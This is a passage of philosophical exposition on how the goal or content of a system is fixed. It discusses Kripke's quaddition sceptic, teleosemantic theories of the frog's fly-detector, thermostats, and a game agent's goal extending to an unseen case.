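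Jared Warren tries to handle mistakes by counting only answers given in normal conditions, when the person is clear-headed and nothing interferes with their thinking. On his account, the person means whatever function they stably compute in those conditions. Critics answer that someone who meant quaddition could also give the sum in those conditions, by mistake. To rule out every such mistake, "normal" would have to require that the person means addition, which is what the account was supposed to explain.

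David Lewis suggested that some properties are more natural than others and therefore easier to mean. Adding is more natural than quadding because it follows the same rule for all numbers, while quadding follows one rule for small numbers and another for large ones. Boghossian doubts that any single notion of naturalness covers both physical properties and mathematical functions. Even if one does, it may not help with the frog, because flies are a more natural kind than small dark moving things, but only the second description fits what the frog's eye detects.

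The argument also applies to the thermostat. "Keep the room at 20 °C" coincides with "keep the room at 20 °C unless the air outside is below −200 °C, and then at 5 °C". No working thermostat of this kind could show the difference, because its parts would fail long before the air got that cold.

Kripke called the conclusion that nobody means anything "insane and intolerable", and proposed on Wittgenstein's behalf that we can go on talking about meaning without the kind of fact the sceptic demanded. Others think that facts about meaning exist but can't be explained in simpler terms. The sceptic's argument does seem to show that behaviour and dispositions alone never exclude every rival. For a thermostat, the remaining rivals can be ones that would never change what it does.

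### Several targets, or an unsettled one

A system may also have more than one target. Packard and McGaugh's rats had learned both the place and the turn, and each kind of learning depended on a different part of the brain. The frog, by contrast, has one mechanism that several descriptions fit, so silencing part of its brain wouldn't reveal separate mechanisms for catching flies and catching food.

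Some philosophers combine the descriptions. Nicholas Agar thinks the frog's signal means "small, dark, moving frog food". Manolo Martínez argues that it refers to the natural kind that explains why those properties go together, roughly flies. *Seeing Past Causes*, a thesis on theories like Neander's, instead allows one state to have several contents that serve different explanatory aims. "Small dark moving thing" helps explain how the frog's eye works, and "food" helps explain why frogs survive.

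Others accept that the question has no exact answer. Karl Bergman argues that the indeterminacy in what the frog represents is fairly mild, somewhat like vagueness, and probably doesn't spread to human beliefs and desires. Frances Egan goes further in a comment on the blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, saying that no existing informational or teleological theory picks out content as exact as we usually take mental content to be. Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, agrees that the existing solutions fail but proposes a new one based on explanation.

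A target can also be clear in familiar cases and unsettled in new ones. Suppose a thermostat controls the temperature of a room, and the owner knocks down the wall to the kitchen. The thermostat will still switch the heater on and off, but its design and history may not determine whether "the room" now includes the kitchen. Similarly, suppose a game agent has only seen gold coins. Its response to its first silver coin may be our first reason to extend its goal one way or the other, rather than evidence of a goal that already covered silver coins.

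### When every feasible test has been done

Suppose two biologists agree about everything the frog does and how its brain works, but still disagree about its target. The theories imply different next steps:

| Position | What could still settle the dispute |
|---|---|
| Millikan and Papineau | evidence about the past, such as what made earlier frogs' snaps useful |
| Neander | evidence about which features selection favoured the eye for detecting |
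| Dretske (1986) | whether the frog can learn new signs of the same thing; if not, there may be no single answer |
| Fodor | what would happen if someone broke each causal link, even if nobody can |
| Dennett | nothing, if the rival interpretations predict equally well |
| Kripke's sceptic | nothing, and no further test or fact could have settled it |

It matters whether a test is impossible or just infeasible. If two interpretations disagree about a case that nobody can set up, Dennett can presumably still say that one of them predicts better, so the dispute has an answer, though we may never learn it. If they agree about every possible case, he would say there is nothing more to learn about which is right.

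History can separate targets even then. Suppose two identical devices each have a heater and a sensor. One designer built the first to keep a room at 20 °C. Another built the second to keep the sensor itself at 20 °C, perhaps to calibrate it, and heats the room only as a means to that end. When sunlight falls on the sensors, both heaters cut their output. On a theory like Millikan's, this response is a mistake in the first device and correct in the second. We could learn of this difference from the designers' notes, but not from any test on the devices.

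Predicting the frog's behaviour doesn't require choosing between these theories, but judging whether the frog got what it was after does. If a frog fills its stomach with pellets, every snap hit its target on Neander's theory and missed it on Millikan's, though both theories predict that the frog will starve.
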